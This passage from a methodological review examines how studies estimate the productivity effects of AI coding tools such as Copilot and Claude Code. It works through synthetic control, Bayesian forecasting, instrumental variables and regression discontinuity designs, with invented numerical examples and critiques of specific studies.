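Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54, or 54% more files. Applied again at each later stage, the formula predicts 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases, which are fairly close to the estimates. With these values, even unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

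The fit is good, but the model has two adjustable parameters and only five results to match. Anything else that makes later effects smaller will also look like a human bottleneck. A change in the sample could do this, because calculating a percentage change in releases requires at least one release before adoption. That leaves about 14,000 adopters of agents, against 121,000 for commits. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. If people who publish releases resemble the most active quarter, the effect shrinks from 62% for commits to 20% for releases, a much smaller drop than from 109%. Demirer and colleagues find shrinking effects at every level of earlier activity, so the change in the sample probably explains only part of the pattern.

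The measure of releases also has a ceiling, because it counts how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release that week. A project that goes from one release a week to three doesn't change the measure. Large projects may take longer than 30 weeks to release what an agent helped to write.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings in those three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. These trends lack a comparison group, but they suggest that much of the additional software has few users so far, either because it is worse or because people have limited attention for new apps.

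### Holding coding time fixed

Researchers can also use a panel to compare the same person's weeks of heavy and light AI use, which requires no adoption date. Heilman and colleagues did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot in the code editor and used a Poisson model with intercepts for engineers and weeks. To account for busy weeks, they also adjusted for hours spent actively coding and in a web browser. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks with 1 to 41 interactions, 39% more with 42 to 164, and 40.5% more with 165 or more.

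An estimate that adjusts for coding time measures how many more pull requests an engineer completes because of Copilot in the same number of coding hours, rather than how many more she completes in total. Suppose she normally codes for 20 hours and completes 10 pull requests, and Copilot makes each hour 20% more productive. If she still codes for 20 hours, she completes 12. If she codes for 16 hours and spends the rest in meetings, she completes 9.6. If she enjoys the tool and codes for 25 hours, she completes 15. The effect per hour is 20% in all three cases, while the total effect is 20%, −4% or 50%.

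Heilman and colleagues state that they estimate efficiency. They call their estimate a lower bound on the total effect, as long as engineers do not move the time they save into work that produces no pull requests. The engineer with more meetings does not meet that condition.

The adjustment can also bias the estimate of efficiency. In an invented example, a coin toss decides each week whether an engineer uses Copilot. Copilot doesn't change how much she completes. It only adds five hours to her coding time, perhaps because she experiments with it. Hard tasks also add five hours.

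| Tasks that week | Copilot | Coding hours | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 20 | 10 |
| Easy | Yes | 25 | 10 |
| Hard | No | 25 | 6 |
| Hard | Yes | 30 | 6 |

The plain comparison correctly shows no effect on her output, because she averages eight pull requests with Copilot and eight without. But if we compare only the weeks with 25 coding hours, she completes ten with Copilot and six without, a false gain of 67%. The Copilot weeks reached 25 hours because the tool added time to easy tasks, while the other weeks did so because the tasks were hard. If Copilot instead saved five hours a week, the matching weeks would have 20 hours, and Copilot would seem to cut her output by 40%. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because adjusting for coding hours creates it.

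Leaving out coding time brings back the confounding from busy weeks, so the estimate can be biased with or without it. Reporting both estimates would at least show how much the result depends on this choice. Effort measured before the week begins would be a better control because that week's AI use cannot have changed it, but it would miss sudden deadlines.

Sorting people by what they do after adoption creates a similar problem. At the company with the doubling target, the quarter of adopters who used AI most produced about three times as many pull requests after adoption as before, while the lightest users gained nothing. A developer whose project grew quickly would use more AI and be in the top group even if AI did not help her. He et al. treat this comparison as descriptive for that reason. They also leave pull request size out of their main models, because AI may affect the work partly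 by making changes larger.

Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks for other explanations. Pull requests barely increased in weeks when an engineer used Copilot in Word, Teams and similar programs, so general enthusiasm for AI does not explain the result. Shared deadlines probably don't explain it either, because an engineer's coding with Copilot predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests by her teammates. Engineers also reviewed more code in heavy-use weeks, which counts against the idea that they wrote more by reviewing less. The increase in pull requests was largest, at 70%, for those that touched seven or more files, which counts against the idea that engineers split their work into small pieces.

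None of these checks accounts for weeks when an engineer's work happens to suit both Copilot and quick completion. This is a serious concern because the measure of use includes the suggestions that Copilot offers. Autocomplete makes suggestions as people type, so an hour of writing new code produces more "use" than an hour of tracking down a bug, and probably more pull requests too. Counting days of use instead gave a larger estimate, 54%, but days of use also rise with days spent coding. The 40.5% figure is therefore good evidence that an engineer's output is higher in weeks when they use Copilot more, but much weaker evidence of how much of that increase Copilot causes.

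### New projects and new languages

Agents may also change what developers work on. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, examined whether developers write in more programming languages after adopting Claude Code. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and identified languages from 57 million changed files. They dated adoption by the first commit that listed Claude as co-author. Using the group-time estimator, they compared developers who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 with those who had not yet adopted it but would by January 2026.

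In the month of adoption, developers used 2.5 more languages than expected, compared with an earlier average of 0.9. About 1.2 of their languages were new, meaning they had not used them since the start of 2024. The effect on the number of languages fell to 1.2 after one month and 0.7 after two, then faded towards zero.

Much of the initial jump may come from the way the study dates adoption. The average of 0.9 languages includes many months with no public code. In months when these developers used any programming language, they averaged 2.9 before they had Claude Code. A month chosen because it contains a commit could therefore show up to two more languages than average even if the agent had no effect. This problem should be smaller among developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months, but their jump was still 2.1, so the dating method probably does not explain the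 whole increase.

When Quispe and Xu removed the language of each developer's first Claude commit from all of that developer's data, the jump fell to 1.6. It fell to 1.7 when they removed every commit with Claude as co-author, so the agent's own commits do not explain all of the jump. But developers also made 18 more commits without Claude's signature in the month they adopted the agent, so they may have adopted it during a busy spell.

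As a placebo test, they gave each developer a false adoption date twelve months before the real one and used only data from before real adoption. The estimated effect was 0.003 languages, so the design does not find effects at arbitrary dates. But the real dates are not arbitrary, because each falls in a month when the developer was writing code and perhaps starting something new. False dates based on a comparable event without AI, such as the first commit to a new project, would be a harder test.

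The study excludes developers who visibly used another agent before Claude Code, because they had already experienced this kind of tool. It keeps those who tried another agent afterwards, because adopting Claude Code may have led them to try it, and excluding people based on a possible effect of the treatment could bias the results.

None of this separates the effect of the agent from the effect of starting a new project. A Python programmer who decides to build something in Rust may install Claude Code because she does not know Rust. Her first Claude commit and her first Rust commit then appear together, but the decision to start the project caused both. Activity was already rising in the month before adoption, which fits this explanation, although the rise could also reflect developers who used the agent before their first signed commit. Quispe and Xu call their results associations for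 this reason. They argue that a causal claim would need a change in access that developers did not choose, such as a free version that reaches some regions before others, a change in price, or an eligibility cut-off for subscriptions through institutions.

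## Synthetic control and its variants

Difference-in-differences requires a comparison group whose outcomes would have followed the same trend as the adopters' outcomes without adoption. Sometimes no such group exists, especially when researchers study a single team or company. Synthetic control builds a comparison group by weighting non-adopters so that their average outcomes match the adopter's outcomes before adoption.

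### Weighting the controls

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, set out the method in a study of a tobacco-control programme that took effect in California in 1989. They call the untreated units the donor pool. In the simplest version, the researcher gives each donor j a weight wⱼ and chooses the weights that minimise this sum over the periods before treatment:

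Σ (treated unit's outcome − Σ wⱼ × donor j's outcome)²

No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. Researchers can also match other characteristics that predict the outcome.

Here is an invented example, in merged pull requests per month. The team starts using a coding agent in month 4.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
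| Donor A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Donor C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ½ A + ½ B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

Weights of ½, ½ and 0 reproduce the team's first three months exactly, and no other weights fit as well, because any weight on C would make the synthetic team grow too slowly. In month 4 the chosen weights give (11 + 19) / 2 = 15, so the estimated effect is 18 − 15 = 3. A difference-in-differences estimate that weighted all three donors equally would be 4, because the donors' average rises from 12 before adoption to 14 after it, while the team's rises from 12 to 18.

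The limits on the weights keep the synthetic team's output between the lowest and the highest donor's. This prevents extrapolation, but it also means these donors cannot match a team that merges 30, 32 and 34. The problem is common with coding agents, since the busiest developers often adopt first. Measuring output per engineer helps if the adopting team is merely bigger, but not if its engineers are also more productive. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the match is poor.

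Matching a team's outcomes over a long period can account for unmeasured differences. Suppose some teams depend heavily on a product that ships at irregular intervals. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between these teams and others, but not a gap that widens before each release. If a weighted group of donors has matched a team's outcomes through many releases, the group probably depends on the product to a similar degree.

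A synthetic control that closely matches the treated unit over a short period before treatment may do so by chance. In *Using Synthetic Controls*, Abadie (2021) warns that the risk of matching noise grows when there are few periods before treatment, many donors and a volatile outcome. A study that picks donors from thousands of GitHub projects and matches them on six months of commits has all three problems.

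### Choosing the donors

Abadie and colleagues dropped 11 states from the donor pool because they had introduced similar tobacco programmes or sharply raised cigarette taxes. Only five of the remaining 38 states received any weight: Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%). Readers can therefore judge whether the comparison is sensible, which is much harder with a regression that draws on every state.

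By the same rule, a study of one coding agent should drop teams that adopted a rival agent from the donor pool. Hidden AI use makes these teams hard to identify, and any AI use that remains among the donors will usually lower the estimate.

Abadie also recommends dropping donors that had large shocks of their own and donors very unlike the treated unit. The average of a hobby project and a corporate one may match a mid-sized team's commits for a year, but it may not respond to a new deadline as the team would. The choice is harder when the treatment spills over to a donor. The team in the next office shares the adopters' deadlines and managers, so it may be the best match available, but its engineers may also have to review the adopters' extra pull requests. Dropping that team removes this interference but worsens the match.

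### Placebo runs on the donors

Conventional standard errors are hard to justify when only one unit is treated. Abadie and colleagues instead repeat the analysis for every donor, as if that donor had been the treated one. Some donors match their synthetic versions poorly even before the treatment date, so a large gap afterward means little. To allow for this, they divide each unit's average squared gap after the date by its average squared gap before.

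California's ratio was about 130, higher than any of the 38 donors' ratios. If the treated state had been picked at random, it would have had a 1/39 (0.026) chance of ranking first. The estimated effect was a fall of almost 20 packs of cigarettes per person per year, or about 25%.

With only three donors, as in the team example, the p-value can't be lower than 1/4. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 donors.

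Adding more donors does not solve the problem of timing, because the p-value measures only how unusual the team's rise was. A big project that began in the same month as the agent's adoption could explain the rise equally well.

Synthetic control helps prevent researchers from choosing the comparison that gives the result they want. The weights depend only on data from before the treatment, so a company could publish them before it hands out licences.

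### Latent factors and many adopters

Studies of open-source software usually have hundreds of adopters with different start dates. In *Generalized Synthetic Control Method*, Xu (2017) combines synthetic control with the fixed-effects models used in difference-in-differences. The outcome of project i in month t without the tool is:

Yᵢₜ(0) = αᵢ + βₜ + λᵢ₁f₁ₜ + … + λᵢᵣfᵣₜ + εᵢₜ

As before, αᵢ and βₜ are the project and month intercepts. Each f is a latent factor, a pattern over time that the researcher infers from the data, and each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the project follows that pattern. The estimation has three steps:

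1. Estimate the month intercepts and factors from projects that never adopt.
2. Use each adopter's earlier months to estimate its own intercept and loadings.
3. Combine them to predict what the adopter would have done without the tool, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome.

To choose the number of factors, the researcher hides one earlier month at a time and checks which number predicts the hidden months best.

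In the team example, a single factor f with values 0, 1, 2 and 2.5 explains all the donors. A follows 6 + 2f, B follows 14 + 2f, and C stays at 12 with a loading of zero. The team's first three months fit 10 + 2f, which predicts 15 in month 4 and again gives an effect of 3. This method can also handle the team that merges 30, 32 and 34. It predicts 30 + 5 = 35, although no donor comes close to that level. This prediction requires extrapolating beyond the donors, which ordinary synthetic control avoids.

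The method suits large sets of projects with staggered adoption and long histories. It works poorly for projects that adopt an agent within weeks of their creation, because they have too few months before adoption to estimate their loadings. If the best number of factors is zero, only the project and month intercepts remain, and the method again relies on parallel trends.

### Copilot in open-source projects

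*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) is an early application of synthetic control methods to AI coding tools. It studied GitHub Copilot in 2021 and 2022, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool. GitHub gave the researchers the monthly share of each project's contributors who used Copilot, so they did not have to search for public traces of its use. They compared 4,491 projects that had Copilot users with 3,146 that had none and whose developers worked in code editors that did not support Copilot.

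Projects merged 5.9% more pull requests after their developers started using Copilot. The number of developers with a merged pull request rose by 3.4%, and the average number of merged pull requests per developer rose by 2.1%. Core developers, who maintain the project, gained more than occasional contributors did, raising their share of merged pull requests by about five percentage points.

But coordination took longer. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 8%, and comments per merged pull request rose by 6.5%. Core developers completed more reviews than before, so neglect of reviews does not explain the delay. Adjusting for the number of pull requests submitted to the project hardly changed the estimated delay. Projects still merged 4.1% more pull requests within three days of submission. The total number of bug reports rose, but the number per merged pull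 request did not rise significantly.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the comparison. Song and colleagues give several alternatives in their appendix, shown here as percentages:

| | Merged pull requests | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +5.9% | +8% |
| Same editors, with later Copilot users as controls | +3.1% | +5.7% |
| Two-way fixed effects | +2.9% | +3.7% |
| Adding projects with only two developers | +1.3% | +8.7% |
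| Matched pairs, with June 2021 as everyone's start date | +18.8% | +16.0% |

All ten estimates are positive and statistically significant, but the last row gives reason for caution. It treats every project that ever used Copilot as having started in June 2021, when the preview came out, although many started later. Song and colleagues expect this to understate the effect, because it counts months without Copilot as treated. But the estimated gain in merged pull requests is three times the main estimate. The projects that adopted Copilot later may already have been growing faster than the others before they used it. The matched sample has only 2,122 projects, and these may also have benefited more than the rest.

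The absence of latent factors shows only that adding them did not improve predictions for the months before adoption. Song and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the intercepts had already accounted for unobserved changes over time, but if a project gained several keen developers in the month it started using Copilot, its earlier data would not show this. The study predates coding agents. It is good evidence that projects with Copilot users merged more code and took longer over each change, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

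### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Another variant keeps the donor weights but drops the requirement that donors match the adopters' level. In *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018) choose weights that make the donors run parallel to the treated units before adoption. They also weight the earlier periods, favouring those that best predict the donors' later outcomes. The estimate is then:

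effect = (adopters' later average − their weighted earlier average) − (the same difference for the weighted donors)

Suppose the busy team's outcome is 30, 32 and 34 in the first three months and 38 in the fourth. Any mixture of donors A and B runs parallel to it through month 3. From month 3 to month 4 the team gains 4 and the mixture gains 1, so the effect is 3. Ordinary synthetic control would put all its weight on B, the closest donor, and give a much too large effect of 38 − 19 = 19.

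Arkhangelsky and colleagues also add a penalty that spreads the weights over more donors, so one unusual donor has less influence. The estimate can depend heavily on the method. They estimated that California's programme reduced annual cigarette sales by 27.4 packs per person with difference-in-differences, 19.8 with synthetic control and 13.4 with their own method.

The basic version assumes that all treated units start together, so it suits a tool that reaches many developers on one date. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) used it as a second method for studying Copilot because the treatment was not staggered. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) applied it to GitHub data. Researchers can adapt it to staggered adoption, but the weights on earlier periods are often largest for the last few months before adoption. When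 developers choose their own start dates, a burst of activity that begins before adoption can therefore raise the baseline and lower the estimate.

### Forecasting the adopters' output

Bayesian structural time series turns the comparison into a forecast. The researcher averages the adopters into one series and fits a model to the period before adoption. In simplified form:

adopters' output = their own trend + weekly pattern + b₁ × control series 1 + … + bₖ × control series k + error

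The model then uses the control series to forecast the adopters' output after adoption, and the effect is the gap between the actual output and the forecast. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, including the forecast and the effect. If the model is right, a 95% credible interval contains the effect with 95% probability. The coefficients on the control series can be negative or add up to more than one, so the model can scale up the swings of a control group whose output varies less than the adopters'.

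This approach suits company telemetry, which can supply hundreds of days of regular data and a clear common start date. It is a poor choice for a small open-source project that has 40 commits one month and none the next. The forecast also becomes less certain the further it runs past the start date.

### Microsoft's command-line agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used this method to estimate the effect of Microsoft engineers adopting two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They counted engineers as adopters if they used either agent between January 5 and 11. The comparison group was a sample of people who created pull requests but never used either agent. Both groups were limited to people who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week window before the rollout and whose earlier output was not unusually high or low.

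The outcome was the number of pull requests per engineer per day that were merged within 28 days of creation. The model learned from 461 days before January 5 and forecast the next 115.

Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than forecast (95% credible interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a placebo test, Murphy-Hill and colleagues moved the start date to October 6, 2025, when there should have been no effect, and estimated an effect of −1.1% (−10.6% to 8.6%). The model therefore did not produce a large false effect, but the interval is consistent with a bias of several percentage points.

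The gain also lasted through the four months of data, unlike the brief rise in lines added after open-source projects adopted Cursor. It was 29.4% in February (17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% in March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). These intervals are wide enough that the gain could have stayed constant or fallen by half, but the interval for March and April excludes zero.

The adopters chose to open an agent in the first full working week of January, when some may have been starting new work. The false date of October 6 can't test for this timing problem, and neither can the false dates in Quispe and Xu's study.

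### Ten nearly identical control groups

The comparison pool also limits how much weighting can help. Murphy-Hill and colleagues randomly divided the never-users into ten groups and used each group's daily average as a control series, so the series differ only by chance. If engineers' monthly output has a standard deviation of six pull requests and each group has 800 people, the typical difference between two groups' averages is 6 × √(2/800) = 0.3 pull requests. The ten series therefore follow nearly the same path, and weighting them is little better than taking one overall average. Much smaller groups would differ more, but only because of noise.

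Suppose half the never-users merge a steady 10 pull requests a month, while the other half work on growing products and go from 10 to 14. Every random group goes from 10 to about 12. If the adopters all work on growing products, no weighted average of these groups can reach 14. Grouping developers by product would have solved the problem, because the model could have put all its weight on the groups with growing products. Grouping by seniority or earlier output might also have helped.

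The model is more flexible than a weighted average, so it can scale the common trend or use the adopters' own earlier trend. Neither adjustment helps if growing products start to outpace the others only after January. The 24.0% is best read as a difference-in-differences estimate with a flexible trend, because the pool lacked the close match that makes synthetic control persuasive.

Who counts as a never-user also depends on what people did after the rollout. An engineer who went on long leave in February had little chance to try an agent, so she stayed in the pool while her output fell to zero. A colleague who became busier and tried an agent in March left the pool. Both cases lower the controls' output and make the agents look better. The October placebo can't detect this problem because it predates these changes. An analyst could avoid it by choosing controls based on what they had done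 up to January 5 and keeping them even if they adopted later, but the estimate would then shrink as more of them adopted.

Despite these problems, the study is strong evidence that early adopters' output rose relative to that of colleagues who never used the agents. It is less certain how much of the 24.0% the agents caused.

### Weeks with and without the agents

In a separate analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks when an engineer used an agent with weeks when the same engineer did not. They used a Poisson model with intercepts for engineers and weeks, as in Heilman and colleagues' study of Copilot in the editor, but did not adjust for time spent coding. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days.

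This analysis needs no never-users, so the weaknesses of the comparison pool do not affect it. But days of use partly measure days at work. An engineer who merges one pull request and opens an agent every working day, with no benefit from the agent, would have five days of use and five pull requests in a full week, but three of each in a week with two days of leave. Her output would be 67% higher in the full week, while the reported gap between three and five days of use is about 31% (1.501 / 1.150). Week intercepts account for public holidays but not for one person's leave. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the pattern as an association and mention that weeks of heavy use may also contain easier tasks.

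Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, output in weeks with any use was 24.9% higher for users of Copilot's agent and 11.4% higher for users of Claude Code. These figures don't establish how much better one agent is than the other, because Claude Code had first gone to particular divisions and individuals, and the two groups may have used their agents for different tasks. A week with "any use" could also mean one day of use in one group and five in the other.

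At three days of use a week, the estimated gain was 21.3% for mid-level engineers, and larger for junior engineers and senior managers. It was largest for people in their first year at Microsoft. The analysis left out anyone with less than six months at the company, but the remaining newcomers may still have been learning the job, in which case their output would have risen even without an agent.

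## Instruments and eligibility rules

Matching, weighting and forecasting can make adopters' past output resemble a comparison group's, but developers still choose when to start using AI. Researchers can avoid relying on that choice by using an instrument, which is something else that changes AI use. If a company allocates licences by lottery, for example, the draw affects who uses the tool regardless of anyone's deadlines or enthusiasm. The researcher compares all the winners, including those who never used the tool, with everyone who did not win, then calculates how large the effect of use must be to explain the difference.

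### Four conditions and a ratio

Whether a developer gets access to a tool is a valid instrument for AI use under four conditions. Relevance means access changes how many people use AI. Independence means access is unrelated to how productive people would have been anyway, as in a lottery. Exclusion means access changes output only by changing AI use. Monotonicity means access doesn't make anyone stop using AI. Researchers can check relevance in the data, but must argue for the other three from what they know about how people got access.

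With D = 1 for people who use AI and Y for output, the effect of use is a ratio:

effect of use = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

The effect of use is the intent-to-treat effect of access divided by the rise in use. Suppose access raises use from 10% to 50% of developers, and raises average output by 8% of what they produce without AI. Access changed whether only 40% of developers used AI, so the whole gain must come from them, and the effect of use is 8% / 0.4 = 20%.

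Now suppose that access comes with a training course, which raises average output by 2% even among people who never use AI. This violates exclusion. The true effect of use is (8 − 2) / 0.4 = 15%, so the estimate of 20% is 5 points too high, because dividing by the rise in use also divides the 2-point error by 0.4.

Hidden AI use usually makes a difference-in-differences estimate too small, but it can make the ratio used here too large. If the logs miss half the users in both groups, a rise in use from 10% to 50% appears as a rise from 5% to 25%, and the estimated effect becomes 8 / 0.2 = 40% instead of 8 / 0.4 = 20%.

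### Whose effect the ratio measures

The 20% in the example are the developers who use AI if they get access and not otherwise. Statisticians call them compliers, and the average effect on them is the local average treatment effect. The 10% who would use AI anyway and the 50% who would not use it even with access behave the same way in both groups, so they don't contribute to the difference between the groups.

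Compliers may differ from other users. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, give two opposite examples for a company that offers a tool by email. Junior developers who still read every email may be the most likely to respond, and may gain more than average. People who write little code may also respond, but they have less to gain.

Without monotonicity, the ratio may not match the effect of AI on any group of developers. Suppose access comes with monitoring, so 5% of developers give up the AI they had been using privately, while 45% start using the company's tool. Use rises by 40 percentage points. If the people who start gain 20% and the people who stop lose a benefit of 60%, average output rises by 0.45 × 20 − 0.05 × 60 = 6%. The ratio is then 6 / 0.4 = 15%, which is smaller than the effect on either group.

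### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes use of the coding agent. Suppose the effect of access on output has a margin of error of 2 points. If access raises use by 40 points, the margin on the effect of use is about 5 points. If access raises use by 4 points, the margin is about 50. With the weaker instrument, the training course would also bias the estimate by 50 points instead of 5.

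Ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable, because the rise in use is itself an estimate and may be close to zero. A common check is the F-statistic for the first stage, the regression of use on the instrument. With one instrument, F is the squared ratio of the estimated rise in use to its standard error. A rise of 4 points with a standard error of 2 gives an F of 4, below the usual minimum of 10. A high F shows that the instrument changes use, but it is not evidence of independence or exclusion.

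### Random access at three companies

Cui and colleagues used randomly assigned access to GitHub Copilot as an instrument for using it. Their experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool. Microsoft gave access to about half of 1,746 developers, and Accenture gave it to 61% of 320. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers in a random order over six weeks. After exclusions, the combined analysis covers 4,867 developers.

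Microsoft randomized which developers got access to Copilot, but those developers chose whether to use it. Two weeks after the first email, 8.5% of the developers with access had signed up. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5% within two weeks, but the experiment ended in April because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. Cui and colleagues therefore give more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups. Otherwise, the long period after everyone got access would have weakened the instrument.

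This table shows estimates of how Copilot use affects weekly pull requests, with standard errors in brackets. The right-hand column applies two-way fixed effects to the same data, a method that relies on developers' own decisions about when to start using it.

| | Random access as instrument | Two-way fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4% (12.9) | +7.6% (2.5) |
| Accenture | +17.9% (18.7) | +52.7% (9.5) |
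| Unnamed company | +54.0% (42.6) | +1.7% (2.5) |
| Combined | +26.1% (10.3) | +6.2% (1.7) |

The combined estimate of about 26% has a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%. Each company's weight depends on the precision of its estimate, so Microsoft gets 64% and Accenture 30%. The unnamed company supplied most of the developers but gets only 6%, because its late teams got access so soon after its early ones that the instrument created a difference in access only briefly.

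The large differences between the two columns don't prove that the observational method failed. The instrument's intervals at Microsoft and Accenture are wide enough to include the fixed-effects estimates. The methods also measure effects on different groups, compliers for the instrument and everyone who adopted for fixed effects. Still, the estimates differ in opposite directions at the two companies, so no simple correction would turn one into the other.

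Accenture's experiment also has an exclusion problem. Developers with access could attend a training session on Copilot, and the company asked managers to encourage its use. If the training only helped people use Copilot better, the estimate is valid for Copilot with training. If the managers' attention also made people work harder, the estimate is too high. With about 60% of the group using Copilot, a gain of 2 points from that attention alone would add about 3 points to the estimated effect of use.

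Other results are mixed. Commits rose by 13.6%, which was not statistically significant. Builds, in which a developer compiles the code to see whether it works, rose by 38.4%. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17.4%, which may mean that people were accepting suggestions and compiling them to look for errors. At Microsoft, build success did not change significantly, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests.

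Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That experiment's estimate for pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%. The experiments are good evidence that Copilot increased the number of pull requests among people who took up the offer, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

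### Free Copilot for top maintainers

Regression discontinuity uses a rule that gives something to everyone on one side of a threshold. People just inside the threshold should be nearly the same as people just outside it, so a jump in outcomes there suggests that the rule had an effect. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) applied this design to a GitHub programme that gives free Copilot to maintainers of popular open-source projects. Most other people had to pay $10 a month after a trial.

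GitHub ranks the projects by a formula that it keeps secret, and their maintainers qualify if the rank is below a cut-off. Hoffmann and colleagues set the cut-off at zero and gave each developer the best rank that any of her projects had reached so far. They then fitted a separate straight line on each side, using ranks from −100 to 100:

outcome = a + b × eligible + c × rank + d × eligible × rank + error

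Here b is the jump at zero. The terms with c and d allow for the possibility that maintainers of more popular projects may behave differently anyway. The method fails if people can manipulate their position, for instance by buying stars to get just inside the cut-off. Developers did not know the formula, and a test found no unusual cluster of people on the favourable side. The method also fails if something else changes at the same cut-off, or if the true relationship is curved and fitting straight lines makes the curve look like a jump. The results held with other ranges of ranks and with curves in place of straight lines.

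These are the main estimates for open-source work after Copilot went on general sale in June 2022:

| | Level without eligibility | Change at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used Copilot | about 10% | +6.1 points |
| Coding as a share of activity | about 44% | +5.4 points |
| Project management as a share of activity | about 40% | −10.0 points |

Coding here includes uploading commits and opening pull requests, while project management includes handling reported issues and reviewing other people's work. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that Copilot lets maintainers spend more of their effort on coding because they need less help from others.

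Shares can mislead because a developer who stops answering issues will have a higher coding share even without writing more code. Hoffmann and colleagues report that their findings also hold for absolute amounts of activity. A bigger problem appears when we divide these effects by the rise in use. If eligibility reduced the project-management share only by getting an additional 6.1% of developers to use Copilot, those developers' share must have fallen by an average of 10.0 / 0.061, or about 160 points. This is impossible because a share cannot fall by more than 100 points.

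Some of the effect must therefore have reached people whose own use did not change, or the figures must be distorted in some other way. Eligibility depends on the project, so several of its maintainers qualify together, and one maintainer's use of Copilot could reduce the number of issues her colleagues have to handle, which would be interference. Maintainers on either side of the cut-off may also have differed for reasons unrelated to Copilot. Eligible developers also worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, against a baseline of 22, which a 6-point rise in the use of autocomplete seems unlikely to have caused.

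The first stage is strong enough by the usual standard, with an F-statistic of 17 to 18 when each developer is counted once. The F-statistic is over 400 in weekly data, but those data include the same developers many times, so the lower figure is a safer guide. GitHub did not tell developers that they qualified. This weakened the instrument but makes the exclusion restriction more plausible, because nobody received a badge or message that might have motivated them.

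Even a perfect regression discontinuity measures an effect only near the cut-off, so it would not show how free access affects beginners or the maintainers of the most popular projects. The data also cover only public work, and 45.5% of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the developer had no public activity. The study is reasonable evidence that free access increased Copilot use among these maintainers, but weak evidence about how much Copilot changed their work.

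### Copilot's uneven language support

When GitHub launched Copilot, it supported some programming languages, such as Python, but not others, such as R, which people use mainly for data analysis. Doron Yeverechyahu and colleagues used this difference in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation*. The underlying model could write R, but GitHub left it out for business reasons. Package maintainers didn't make that decision, so the comparison avoids the problem of keen developers choosing to adopt Copilot.

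The study matched 1,187 Python packages with the same number of R packages and compared how the two groups changed after October 2021. Commits to the Python packages rose by 28% to 40% relative to the R packages, depending on the estimator, and new releases rose by 10% to 13%. The data end just before ChatGPT came out, because ChatGPT could help R programmers too.

Commits that added no new functions rose by about 49%, compared with 20% for commits that added some. Yeverechyahu and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps more with maintaining code than with new features, because existing code gives the model more to work from.

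The parallel trends assumption now has to hold between languages. If a popular new machine-learning library made Python packages busier in 2022, the estimate would include its effect. A new version of Python and the release of Google's TensorFlow caused a burst of activity in late 2015 and early 2016, so the researchers avoided those months when choosing an earlier comparison period. When they compared the same Python packages with their own history from 2016 to 2018, they found a smaller rise of 20% to 27%. They also found a rise in Rust packages, which Copilot supported, relative to Haskell packages, which it did not, so a shock confined to Python can't explain all of the results.

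All of these estimates measure the effect of availability, because the researchers did not know which contributors used Copilot and so had no denominator for the ratio. The effect of availability should normally be smaller than the effect of use, because it averages over people who never try the tool. If a quarter of contributors used Copilot, a 28% rise in commits would mean that Copilot raised its users' commits by 112%. Song and colleagues, who had GitHub's records of use, found only 5.9% more merged pull requests in projects with Copilot users. Pull requests and commits are different measures, but the gap suggests that the Python estimate may include the effect of something besides Copilot.

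*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for projects owned by Microsoft. It compares projects in the five languages that GitHub endorsed for Copilot's preview in June 2021, including Python and JavaScript, with projects in seven others, including Java and C++. The study uses Microsoft projects because the company's employees were among the few people with early access, which should make the effect of availability closer to the effect of use. But if some people also used Copilot for the other seven languages, the comparison understates its effect.

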